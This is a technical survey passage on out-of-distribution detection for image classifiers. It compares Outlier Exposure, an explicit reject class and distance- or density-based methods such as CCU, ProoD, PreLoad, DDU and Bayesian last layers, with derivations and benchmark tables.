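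The 10% figure comes from one network design and one set of outliers, but the conflict behind it is general. A user may want a foggy photograph of a dog labelled "dog", and training for uncertainty on a wide range of unfamiliar images makes that less likely. The paper therefore recommends deciding first whether a system should classify changed inputs or flag them.

The theoretical part of the critique goes too far in one respect, because a network with only the known classes can estimate familiarity. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis, the ideal confidence already depends partly on $r(x)$, the probability that the input is in-distribution. With perfect energy fine-tuning, the energy depends only on $r(x)$, rising from a low target value to a high one as $r(x)$ falls from 1 to 0, while the softmax probabilities still describe the classes. Training can use the overall level of the logits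 for familiarity because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities.

But $r(x)$ compares the labelled data with the outliers used in training. It may be wrong for other outliers, and it is undefined where there is no data of either kind. So the stronger objection to Outlier Exposure is about what the training outliers cover, not how many outputs the classifier has. Bitterwolf and colleagues even see a possible benefit in mixing the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that including the class probabilities in a closely related score makes detection depend less on the choice of training outliers.

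Other defences of these scores are empirical. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that outliers in real data often have flatter logits than familiar inputs, with a lower peak and higher values for the other classes. It proposes using the average gap between the top logit and the others as a score, which is much like ODIN at a very high temperature. Even according to the critique, plain confidence remains among the best detectors on many benchmarks, and pretraining on many classes generally helps. These findings are consistent with the critique's main point, because a score can be useful on average even if there is no reason to expect it to be low on a particular outlier.

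### What a threshold guarantees

As Yang and colleagues note, people typically set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution data. This needs no outliers, only held-out familiar inputs. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes the formal version, which turns any score into a statistical test with a limit on false alarms. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of the held-out inputs and $s$ is the score of a new one, the test computes

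$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s\}}{n + 1}$$

and flags the new input if $p \le 0.05$. With 999 held-out inputs, it flags a new one if at most 49 of them score as low. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A threshold on random scores would satisfy it and still accept 95% of outliers. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold on confidence can accept exactly the right share of familiar inputs and miss every outlier beyond $x = 5$.

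The guarantee also holds only on average over familiar inputs. With ten equally common classes, a detector could accept 95% of inputs overall while accepting 99% from nine classes and only 59% from the tenth. The tenth class would probably be easy to confuse with another. The guarantee also no longer applies when the inputs change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if every patient still has one of the known conditions.

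A confidence threshold's miss rate, the share of outliers it accepts, depends on the kind of outlier. At the same threshold, the CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure rejected the noise within the pixel range but accepted the scaled noise. Testing on held-out outliers therefore measures the miss rate only for outliers of that kind. Raising the threshold lowers the miss rate for outliers that receive lower confidence than the familiar inputs, but if the outliers receive higher confidence, the familiar inputs are rejected first.

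Even if we know the miss rate, we can't work out from it alone what fraction of the flagged inputs are outliers. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are outliers, and the detector misses half of them and flags 5% of familiar inputs. It then flags 50 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only about one in eleven flagged inputs is an outlier.

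## Adding a separate class for outliers

A network trained with a uniform target can only mark an input as unfamiliar by spreading its probability evenly across the known classes. The alternative is to add a reject class and label every training outlier with it. The cat, chicken and dog classifier then has four outputs, and a photograph of a lorry belongs to the fourth.

Lee and colleagues tried this as an alternative to their own loss. The softmax runs over all $K+1$ logits, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy for both kinds of input:

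$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(K+1 \mid x)\big]$$

On an outlier, the loss gradient is $p_{K+1} - 1$ for the reject logit and $p_k$ for the logit of each known class $k$. Training therefore raises the reject logit and lowers the others. These gradients shrink as $p_{K+1}$ approaches 1 but never reach zero, whereas the KL term's gradient is zero when the logits are equal.

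### The largest slope instead of a tie

Theorem 3.1 also applies to a network with a reject class, so along almost every ray the network's confidence in one of its classes still approaches 1. Vernekar and colleagues recommended the reject class because this high confidence does no harm if the network predicts the reject class.

A confident classifier can keep its output uniform throughout an unbounded region only if all $K$ classes have the same slope vector there. For a CIFAR-10 network, that means $9 \times 3{,}072 = 27{,}648$ equations in every such region, and a tiny change to the weights can break any of them. A reject class only needs a larger slope than each known class along the rays that end up in the region. These inequalities usually still hold after a small change to the weights.

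The earlier example with one input shows why training might satisfy them. The labelled examples are again A at $x = 1$ and B at $x = -1$, with outliers at 3 and $-3$. Suppose the logits are $2.5x$ for A, $-2.5x$ for B, and

$$z_{\text{reject}} = -2.5 + 7.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 7.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$$

| $x$ | Role | A's logit | Reject logit | Predicted class | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
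| 1 | Labelled example of A | 2.5 | −2.5 | A | 0.987 |
| 2 | – | 5 | 5 | Tie | 0.5 |
| 3 | Training outlier | 7.5 | 12.5 | Reject | 0.993 |
| 5 | – | 12.5 | 27.5 | Reject | 0.9999997 |
| 7 | – | 17.5 | 42.5 | Reject | Above 0.9999999 |

Between the labelled example and the outlier, the reject logit must go from below A's logit to above it. If both logits continue their linear trends past the outlier, the reject class's lead keeps growing. The same extrapolation that makes the confident classifier fail far from its training data therefore helps the reject class.

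Nothing guarantees this outcome, as Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge. If we remove the outlier at $-3$, the network can drop the last term of the reject logit without raising its training loss. It then labels $x = -3$ as B with a probability of 0.99995. So the outliers have to surround the data, which is easy with one input dimension and hard with thousands. The method can also fail if the reject logit bends downward beyond the training points. For example, subtracting $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4)$ from it changes nothing at any training point, but A overtakes the reject class at $x = 6$ and has a probability of 0.993 at $x = 7$.

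### Two clusters in the plane

Vernekar and colleagues trained their confident classifier on boundary outliers, but it was still overconfident farther from the training data. When they trained a network with a reject class on the same outliers, it assigned the distant test points to that class.

Neither network was clearly better when the training outliers came from the whole square, a setting in which the confident classifier had also worked. Vernekar and colleagues consider the choice of loss arbitrary in this case.

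The evidence is again a few plots, and they aren't directly comparable. The plot for the confident classifier shows its confidence, while the one for the reject class shows only which class has the highest probability. A point assigned to the reject class would look the same whether that class had a probability of 0.4 or 0.999.

### Noise multiplied by 10,000

Rashid and colleagues included a reject class in their tests on very distant inputs. The table gives its FPR95 over five training runs, with error bars.

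| Labelled data | Scaled noise | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |
| Clothing | 53.5% ± 22.5 | 100% ± 0.0 |
| House numbers | 80% ± 20 | 80% ± 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% ± 20 | 40% ± 24.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% ± 20 | 20% ± 20 |

On both CIFAR datasets, where Outlier Exposure accepted every distant input, the reject class did far better on average. But if the error bars are standard errors, each run on colour images probably either rejected all the distant inputs or accepted them all. If one run out of five accepts everything and the other four accept nothing, the mean acceptance rate is 20%, with a standard error of 20 points. If two runs accept everything, the mean is 40%, with a standard error of 24.5 points.

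That is roughly what we'd expect from a method that depends on which class happens to get the steepest slope. The scaled noise images all point in similar directions, so a given network is likely to give them similar predictions. It is less obvious why the random directions should also succeed or fail together. Someone who trains a single CIFAR-10 network can't tell from its accuracy whether it will succeed or fail on these inputs.

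The digit networks succeeded on scaled noise in every run but almost never succeeded in random directions. This is probably because the training outliers had no negative pixel values, as with Outlier Exposure.

Within the pixel range, the reject class also did better than Outlier Exposure, with an average FPR95 of 5.7% versus 11.7% for CIFAR-10 and 27.5% versus 60.2% for CIFAR-100. But as Rashid and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more heavily, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew more with a reject class than with Outlier Exposure, perhaps because corrupted photographs resemble the training outliers. To make the classifier reliable far from the training data, they then redesigned the reject class's logit so that it must dominate the others far enough away.

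### The same information, packed differently

Where there is plenty of data, the two losses are closely related. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a perfectly trained network would output under each. Let $r(x)$ again be the probability that $x$ is in-distribution. The ideal network with a reject class gives

$$p(k \mid x) = r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(k \mid x), \qquad p(K+1 \mid x) = 1 - r(x)$$

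If we take the reject class's probability and share it equally among the $K$ known classes, we get

$$r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}$$

which is the ideal output of a confident classifier when both losses assume the same proportion of outliers. So we can always compute the confident classifier's answer from the reject class's answer. We can't always go back, because sharing out the probability can make an ambiguous input look the same as an unfamiliar one.

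Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a network that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin varies by country and the other is the same everywhere. Half the training photographs show the common side, and the training outliers are poker chips. An ideal classifier trained to be uncertain on outliers gives every country the same probability for a poker chip, but it must do the same for the common side of a real coin, so no threshold on its confidence can separate the two. A network with a reject class can separate them, because it can recognize the common side as a coin and give the reject class a low probability.

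With a reject class, there are also two possible scores. The first is $1 - p_{K+1}$, which ideally equals $r(x)$ and doesn't depend on how confidently the network chooses among the known classes. The second is the largest probability among the known classes, ideally $r(x)\max_k p_{\text{in}}(k \mid x)$, which is high only if the input looks familiar and fits one class well. With 20 countries, the second score is 0.05 for the common side of a coin and 0 for a poker chip, so it still separates them, but only slightly.

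The coin problem seems to be rare in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks in five settings with large, varied collections of outlier photographs. FPR95 averaged 19.5% with Outlier Exposure, 19.3% with a reject class and the first score, and 19.6% with a reject class and the second score, compared with 60.8% with ordinary training.

The choice of score mattered more on particular datasets. A CIFAR-10 network trained with OpenImages photographs as outliers accepted 2.4% of house numbers when using the first score and 7.5% when using the second. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the labelled data, it accepted 72% with the first score and 55% with the second. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the second score as the safest option when nobody knows what the outliers will be.

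They also trained a variant in which the extra output is a separate yes-or-no detector that shares all the earlier layers with the classifier. The classifier's own outputs had no training target for outliers, yet its confidence detected them much better on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 29% instead of 53%. The benefit must come through the shared layers, which supports the idea that outlier training helps on images partly by changing the features the network extracts.

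The two losses' similar results on photographs didn't carry over to distant noise, where neither ideal solution applies.

### House numbers as the only outliers

Lee and colleagues judged the reject class much less favourably. Their labelled data were almost certainly CIFAR-10 photographs, with house numbers as the outliers, although their text says the reverse, which seems to be a slip. Their table lists house numbers as the outliers seen in training, and the classifier trained with the confidence loss has an accuracy of 80.56%, exactly that of their CIFAR-10 classifier.

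Each input's score was $1 - p_{K+1}$. At the usual threshold, the reject class detected 99.6% of house numbers but 0.0% of TinyImageNet photographs, scenes and Gaussian noise. The confidence loss detected between 3.3% and 10.5% of each of these last three. The reject class's AUROC on TinyImageNet was 5.2%, so in about 95% of pairs the network scored the TinyImageNet photograph as less outlier-like than the CIFAR-10 photograph. Using ODIN's temperature and input changes raised the AUROC to 47%, still slightly below chance.

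Lee and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which the extra class learns to recognise only house numbers. Vernekar and colleagues suggested that the generated outliers had not followed the boundary of the data closely enough. This can't be literally right, because the outliers in this experiment were real images, not images generated by the GAN. But the outliers may still have followed the boundary poorly, since images of house numbers would not surround a varied set of photographs.

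Bitterwolf and colleagues later used the same pair of datasets with a more accurate network, which lets us check the result. The table shows FPR95, with a separate column for each of the two reject-class scores.

| Test outliers | Outlier Exposure | Reject class, $1 - p_{K+1}$ | Reject class, largest known-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 55% | 62% |
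| OpenImages photographs | 66% | 64% | 67% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 56% | 39% | 57% |
| Faces | 77% | 68% | 78% |
| Smooth noise | 41% | 0.5% | 19% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Average | 64% | 54% | 63% |

Here the reject class's own probability did better than Outlier Exposure on every kind of photograph and failed completely only on uniform noise. Adding a class therefore doesn't always produce the zeros that Lee and colleagues got. Their result may depend on their network, which classified only about 80% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95% here.

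The advantage isn't dependable either. The same score had a lower AUROC than Outlier Exposure, 83.6% compared with 88.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the labelled data, its average FPR95 was also worse, at 77% compared with 74%. None of the versions in the table detected unfamiliar photographs well. They all separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and Bitterwolf and colleagues think this task was so easy that the networks learned little that applied to anything else.

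### Outliers made with an autoencoder

Training a reject class on outliers from all sides of the data requires a way to produce them. In their second paper, Vernekar and colleagues replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes the class label as an extra input. It encoded each handwritten digit as eight numbers and each picture of clothing as ten.

The method assumes that real images lie near a curved surface inside the space of all possible images. The decoder $g$ turns a code of eight numbers back into an image, so its outputs form an eight-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. An outlier can lie off this surface, or on it but beyond the real examples, and the method generates both kinds.

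**Off the surface.** Let $z$ be the code for a training image $x$. The derivatives of $g$ with respect to the eight numbers give the directions that stay on the surface, at least for a short distance. The method picks a random direction $v$ of length 1 at right angles to all of them and sets

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$$

where $\beta$ is a random step length between 0.1 and 1 (unrelated to the weight in the confidence loss). For digits there are $784 - 8 = 776$ independent directions to choose from. The steps mostly alter the background, where real images hardly vary.

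To make outliers along the surface, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's codes and finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them. It then picks random codes on the ellipsoid's boundary and decodes them into images. These outliers differ from the training images in the digit or garment itself.

The classifier has a reject class and trains on both kinds. In the table, the value before the arrow is the FPR95 of the confidence baseline after ordinary training, and the value after it is the FPR95 of the classifier with the reject class.

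| Test outliers | Digit classifier | Clothing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The other of the two datasets | 1.6% → 0.0% | 84.5% → 4.1% |
| Handwritten letters | 28.0% → 1.6% | 88.1% → 6.4% |
| Printed letters | 13.1% → 0.0% | 83.1% → 0.8% |
| Characters from 50 alphabets | 0.0% → 0.0% | 39.0% → 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 0.0% → 0.0% | 96.9% → 0.2% |
| Points on the sphere | 0.8% → 0.0% | 97.2% → 0.6% |

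Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on digits and from 91.9% to 91.2% on clothing. On the sphere, the clothing classifier's figure was 0.6%, compared with 99.3% for the confident classifier with GAN outliers.

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from each class's average, did slightly better than the reject class in two of the clothing tests but was less consistent. It accepted 2.4% of digits and none of the points on the sphere, but 58% of the characters from 50 alphabets. On the digit classifier, it accepted 94% of clothing images.

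The method was worse at rejecting outliers that came from the same dataset as the labelled data. With digits 0 to 4 as the known classes and 5 to 9 as outliers, it accepted 23.0% of the outliers, compared with 18.2% for ordinary confidence. On the equivalent split of the clothing data, it accepted 19.7%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary confidence.

The comparison with the confident classifier changes both the loss and the outliers, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Vernekar and colleagues also tuned their settings on some of the test outliers, using printed letters for the digit classifier and handwritten letters for the clothing classifier, and reported the better of two scores. They note that covering all 776 directions around every training image would take a lot of computation, although a few outliers seemed to be enough. They tested only small greyscale images.

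### An outlier class for diseased leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a more recent comparison, keeps the outliers fixed. It trained networks to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers label them confidently and wrongly. The table shows FPR95 on outliers the networks had not trained on.

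| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Outlier Exposure | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Explicit outlier class | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The classifier with an outlier class was also slightly more accurate on the leaves, at 94.4% against 93.6% for Outlier Exposure. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* treats the outlier-class result as an approximate upper bound rather than a fair competitor, because labelled outliers are rarely available from the start. This seems too strict, since Outlier Exposure used the same 1,600 pictures and also needed them to be labelled as outliers.

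The better reason for caution is that the two networks differed in other ways. The one with an outlier class was trained starting from ImageNet weights, while Outlier Exposure fine-tuned an already trained leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. The network with the outlier class also used a separate yes-or-no output for every class instead of a softmax. That change alone, with no outliers in training, reduced FPR95 on flowers from 100% to 74.5%, which is lower than with Outlier Exposure.

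## Models with guaranteed low confidence far away

Far from the training data, a reject class gets the highest score only if training happens to make its score grow fastest with distance. Other designs change the output formula so that distance itself lowers the scores of the known classes. Layer normalisation isn't enough, because it only stops the scores from rising with distance and doesn't make them fall.

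### Logits that fade to zero

A radial basis function (RBF) network places a bump on every training example $x_l$ and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the bumps:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly a bump fades. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives every class about the same probability.

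Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives the distance at which this happens. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the bumps, and let $A$ be the largest such total. No bump is higher than $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ at $x$, so no gap between two logits can exceed $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. Every class probability is therefore within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

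$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, all the probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at distances of 2.64 units or more. Making the weights a thousand times larger increases this distance only to 3.72 units.

In the earlier one-input example, with A at $x = 1$ and B at $x = -1$, an RBF network could use a logit gap of $5e^{-(x-1)^2} - 5e^{-(x+1)^2}$. Its confidence would be 0.993 at $x = 1$, 0.523 at $x = 3$ and 0.5000001 at $x = 5$, and it would need no training outliers to achieve this.

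The drawback is that the network compares raw inputs. Two photographs of dogs can differ in almost every pixel, so bumps narrow enough to exclude lorries may also exclude most new photographs of dogs. Hein and colleagues called it a "very important open problem" to get a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) is one attempt to combine the two. According to *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, DUQ compares an input's learned features with one centre per class. Because it measures distance between features rather than between inputs, DUQ can still miss a distant input if the network gives it features similar to those of the training data.

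Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues compared DUQ with an ordinary softmax network on CIFAR-10 in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). DUQ was less accurate (94.6% against 96.0%) and worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images as outliers (an AUROC of 85.9%, against 89.4% using the softmax network's entropy). They also point out that DUQ can't tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, because an input between two centres seems far from both.

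### A uniform prediction that takes over

Meinke and Hein keep the ordinary classifier and mix its output with a uniform prediction. Their model, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), has an estimated density $q_{\text{in}}$ for in-distribution data and another, $q_{\text{out}}$, for outliers. If $s_k(x)$ is the classifier's softmax probability for class $k$, CCU outputs

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)\, s_k(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

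This mixture is the ideal solution of the confidence loss with $\beta = 1$, with estimated densities in place of the true ones. The classifier $s$ can be a ReLU network that becomes certain far from the training data, as long as its share of the mixture shrinks to zero there.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussian bumps, and the outlier bumps must be wider than the in-distribution ones. Take one bump of each kind with the same centre, with a width of $\sigma$ for the in-distribution bump and $\theta$ for the outlier bump. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the ratio of the densities is proportional to

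$$\frac{q_{\text{in}}}{q_{\text{out}}} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{\theta^2}\right)\right)$$

If $\theta > \sigma$, the bracket is positive and the ratio falls to zero, regardless of how the two bumps compare near the centre. If $\theta < \sigma$, the ratio grows without limit, so the classifier determines the prediction far from the data, where it is least reliable.

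The theorem therefore requires every outlier width to exceed every in-distribution width. Training can break this condition, so after each step Meinke and Hein raise any outlier width that is less than twice the largest in-distribution width. Under the condition, no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$ once the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example $x_i$ is at least

$$d(x_i, \mu) + d(\mu, \nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\sqrt{\log\left(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{a}{b}\right)}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

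Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and width of the in-distribution bump whose centre is closest to $x$, measured in units of that bump's width. The outlier bump with the lowest density at $x$ has centre $\nu$, width $\theta$ and peak height $b$, and $a$ is the sum of the in-distribution peak heights. The square bracket is 1.24 when $\theta$ is twice $\sigma$ but 11.7 when $\theta$ is only 10% larger than $\sigma$, so the guarantee starts much further out in the second case.

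The switch can be very sharp when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the in-distribution and outlier densities are single Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, with the same centre and widths of 1 and 2 respectively. Familiar inputs lie about 55 units from the centre, and the two densities are equal at about 75. At 74 units the in-distribution density is $e^{76}$ times the outlier density, but at 77 units it is smaller by a factor of $e^{94}$. An outlier at 70 units therefore gets whatever confidence the classifier itself assigns.

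The distance between two raw images poorly reflects how similar their content is, so CCU rescales distances using the covariance of the labelled data. It also trains the classifier to be uncertain on outliers, as Outlier Exposure does. The table compares test errors, then gives AUROC on the test outliers that Outlier Exposure detected worst.

| Labelled data | Error, ordinary | Error, Outlier Exposure | Error, CCU | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, CCU |
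|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Clothing | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| House numbers | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.9% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

The guarantee reduces performance only slightly, except that error on CIFAR-100 rises by 2.6 points and the digit classifier is worse at detecting letters. Mixing in a uniform prediction never changes which class ranks first, so any loss of accuracy must come from training.

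CCU can also limit confidence throughout a ball around an input. The limit holds because, within the ball, each in-distribution bump is highest at the point nearest the bump's centre, and each outlier bump is lowest at the point farthest from the bump's centre. The searches around noise looked in balls like these and found points where Outlier Exposure gave confident predictions.

### A discriminator with negative weights

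ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, uses the same mixture but replaces the two densities with a small ReLU network called the discriminator. The classifier's share of the mixture is $1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$, where $g(x)$ is the discriminator's output.

All the weights in the discriminator's output layer must be negative. The units feeding that layer are ReLUs, so their outputs are never negative. Along a ray that stays in one linear region, each output either stays constant or grows at a constant rate. If at least one grows, $g$ falls without limit, the classifier's share tends to zero, and the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. Leaky ReLUs can't be used in the last hidden layer because their outputs can become increasingly negative, which would raise $g$.

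The guarantee fails along rays where none of these units grows. In the worst case they are all off, and $g$ reaches its maximum, the output layer's constant. The input then scores as more familiar than any real image. If the constant is 3, the classifier's share of the mixture is 95%. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which the share would stay high, but it fell to zero in all 100 directions they found.

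The discriminator also gives a guarantee close to the data. Meinke and colleagues train it with interval bound propagation, which takes a range of allowed values for every pixel and calculates, layer by layer, how high $g$ could be. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01. If the highest possible share within that range is $r$, confidence can't exceed $r + (1-r)/K$.

ProoD classifies about as accurately as Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 (95.0% versus 94.9%) and CIFAR-100 (77.2% versus 77.3%). With CIFAR-10 as the labelled data and unaltered CIFAR-100 images as outliers, ProoD had an AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 91.1% for Outlier Exposure. The discriminator adds about 16 hours of training on one graphics card for the CIFAR datasets, while the classifier takes just over four.

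The close-range guarantee is weak, though. If an attacker alters every CIFAR-100 outlier within the limit, ProoD's AUROC is provably at least 46.1%, slightly worse than chance but much better than Outlier Exposure's, which fell below 1% under attack. When CIFAR-100 is the labelled data instead, the guaranteed minimum is between 9% and 23%, depending on the outliers.

### A reject logit built from squares

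Rashid and colleagues modify the reject class instead. Their method, PreLoad, computes its logit from the squares of the last layer's features $h_j$, not from the features themselves:

$$z_{\text{reject}} = \sum_j w_j h_j^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The weights are positive and the squares can't be negative, so features that grow in either direction raise the reject logit. The other logits grow only in proportion to the features. If the features become 100 times as large, a known class's logit can become about 100 times as large, but the reject logit becomes about 10,000 times as large.

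Rashid and colleagues prove two guarantees. The weaker one holds for any kind of features and says that no known class's probability can tend to 1. We can see why, and how much it is worth, by completing the square. If $u_{kj}$ are the weights and $b_k$ the constant for class $k$, then

$$z_k - z_{\text{reject}} = b_k - b + \sum_j \big(u_{kj}h_j - w_j h_j^2\big) \le b_k - b + \sum_j \frac{u_{kj}^2}{4 w_j}$$

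A known class's score can therefore exceed the reject class's by at most a fixed amount, however far the input is from the training data. But this limit can be too high to prevent confident predictions. With 100 features, weights of 0.5 for the known class and 0.1 for the reject class, and equal constants, the difference can reach 62.5, so the known class's probability could be within $10^{-27}$ of 1.

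The stronger guarantee, which applies to ReLU networks, is that the probability of the reject class tends to 1 as inputs move outward along almost any ray. The proof only requires that at least one feature grows without limit, but the theorem states a stricter condition, that no two features have the same slope along the ray. Taken literally, this excludes any region where two units are off, because both have a slope of zero there.

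The stronger guarantee fails if every feature stays bounded. Features can stay bounded when all the units in the last hidden layer are off, or when the network uses sigmoid units or layer normalisation. Suppose the only feature is $h$, a known class has logit $h$, and the reject logit is $0.02h^2 - 5$. If $h$ settles at 10 far from the training data, the logits settle at 10 and −3, and the known class keeps a probability of 0.999998 however much farther the input moves.

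Even if $h$ keeps growing, the known class has the highest score until $h$ reaches about 55. PreLoad relies on its training outliers to bring this crossing point close to the data. These are the same outliers used to train Rashid and colleagues' other networks.

In the tests with scaled noise and random directions, PreLoad's FPR95 was 0% for all five datasets, with no variation between runs. The features evidently did grow in these directions. The next table shows average FPR95 on ordinary benchmarks. It includes Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a density-based detector by Mukhoti and colleagues that also scored 0% on every distant test.

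| Labelled data | Outlier Exposure | Ordinary reject class | PreLoad | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 47.7% |
| Clothing | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 35.1% |
| House numbers | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 66.0% |

PreLoad performs about as well as the ordinary reject class here, so squaring the features fixed the distant failures with little or no loss of performance. Adding PreLoad to an already trained CIFAR-10 network in ten passes over the data gave an FPR95 of 12.0%. This is worse than training with PreLoad from scratch but better than the 20.0% from adding Outlier Exposure in the same way.

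### Densities fitted to the features

DDU doesn't need outliers for training. After ordinary training, it fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the labelled data, then flags inputs whose features have a low density. The log of a Gaussian density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so the density tends to zero if the features keep growing along a ray. The classifier's softmax can still be confident about such an input, but DDU flags it because its density is low.

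*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to changes, restates a theorem of this kind from an earlier model, NatPN. Under the theorem, the density of the features tends to zero along almost every ray if the network uses ReLUs, the rows of its slope matrix are independent in each region, and the density has bounded derivatives. A unit that is off has a row of zeros, which breaks the independence condition. If the density is a Gaussian that spreads in every direction, one growing feature is again enough to make it tend to zero.

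DDU's main weakness is the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. They try to prevent it by keeping distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d\big(h(x_1), h(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The left-hand inequality matters for distant inputs because it would force the features to move away as the input does. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage it with skip connections and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. But the inequality can't hold for every pair of inputs if the network has fewer features than input dimensions, since some different inputs must have identical features. DDU's 0% on distant inputs is therefore an experimental result, and a theorem supports it only where the features grow.

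Mukhoti and colleagues got better results on photographs than Rashid and colleagues. With a large network trained on CIFAR-10, DDU raised AUROC from softmax entropy's 94.4% to 97.9% on house numbers and from 89.4% to 91.3% on CIFAR-100, with no loss of accuracy. Rashid and colleagues describe DDU as a Gaussian mixture on top of their ordinary network, so they may have left out the spectral normalisation. For digits and clothing, Rashid and colleagues also used LeNet, a small early design. Mukhoti and colleagues had already found that LeNet's feature densities could not separate digits from clothing.

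Later methods still use feature density, but in different parts of the model. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) builds it into a network that predicts a distribution over class probabilities. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) fits the Gaussians to features from intermediate layers, which may retain more information about the input. A tutorial, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), still presents DDU with spectral normalisation and describes it as much easier to implement than DUQ.

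### Uncertainty about the weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and averages its predictions over that distribution. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* shows that doing this for the last layer alone can keep confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. The paper uses a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining because it centres a Gaussian on the already trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the loss.

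For two classes with features $h$, mean weights $m$ and covariance $S$, the probability of the first class is approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m^\top h}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, h^\top S h}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

As the features grow, the numerator grows in proportion to their length. So does the denominator, because it contains the square root of a quadratic. The fraction therefore levels off, and confidence far away is at most

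$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|m\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain. If $\|m\| = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 4$, the limit is 0.83. If $\lambda_{\min} = 0.5$, it is 0.989, which is hardly a warning.

The same inequality holds for any features, so a network whose confidence is limited to 83% far away can't reach 99% on its own training data. In the paper's two-class CIFAR-10 experiment, the Bayesian last layer lowered average confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise multiplied by 100, but also from 96.3% to 76.4% on real photographs. AUROC for detecting the noise still rose from 11% to 99.5%, because the network was now more confident on the photographs than on the noise.

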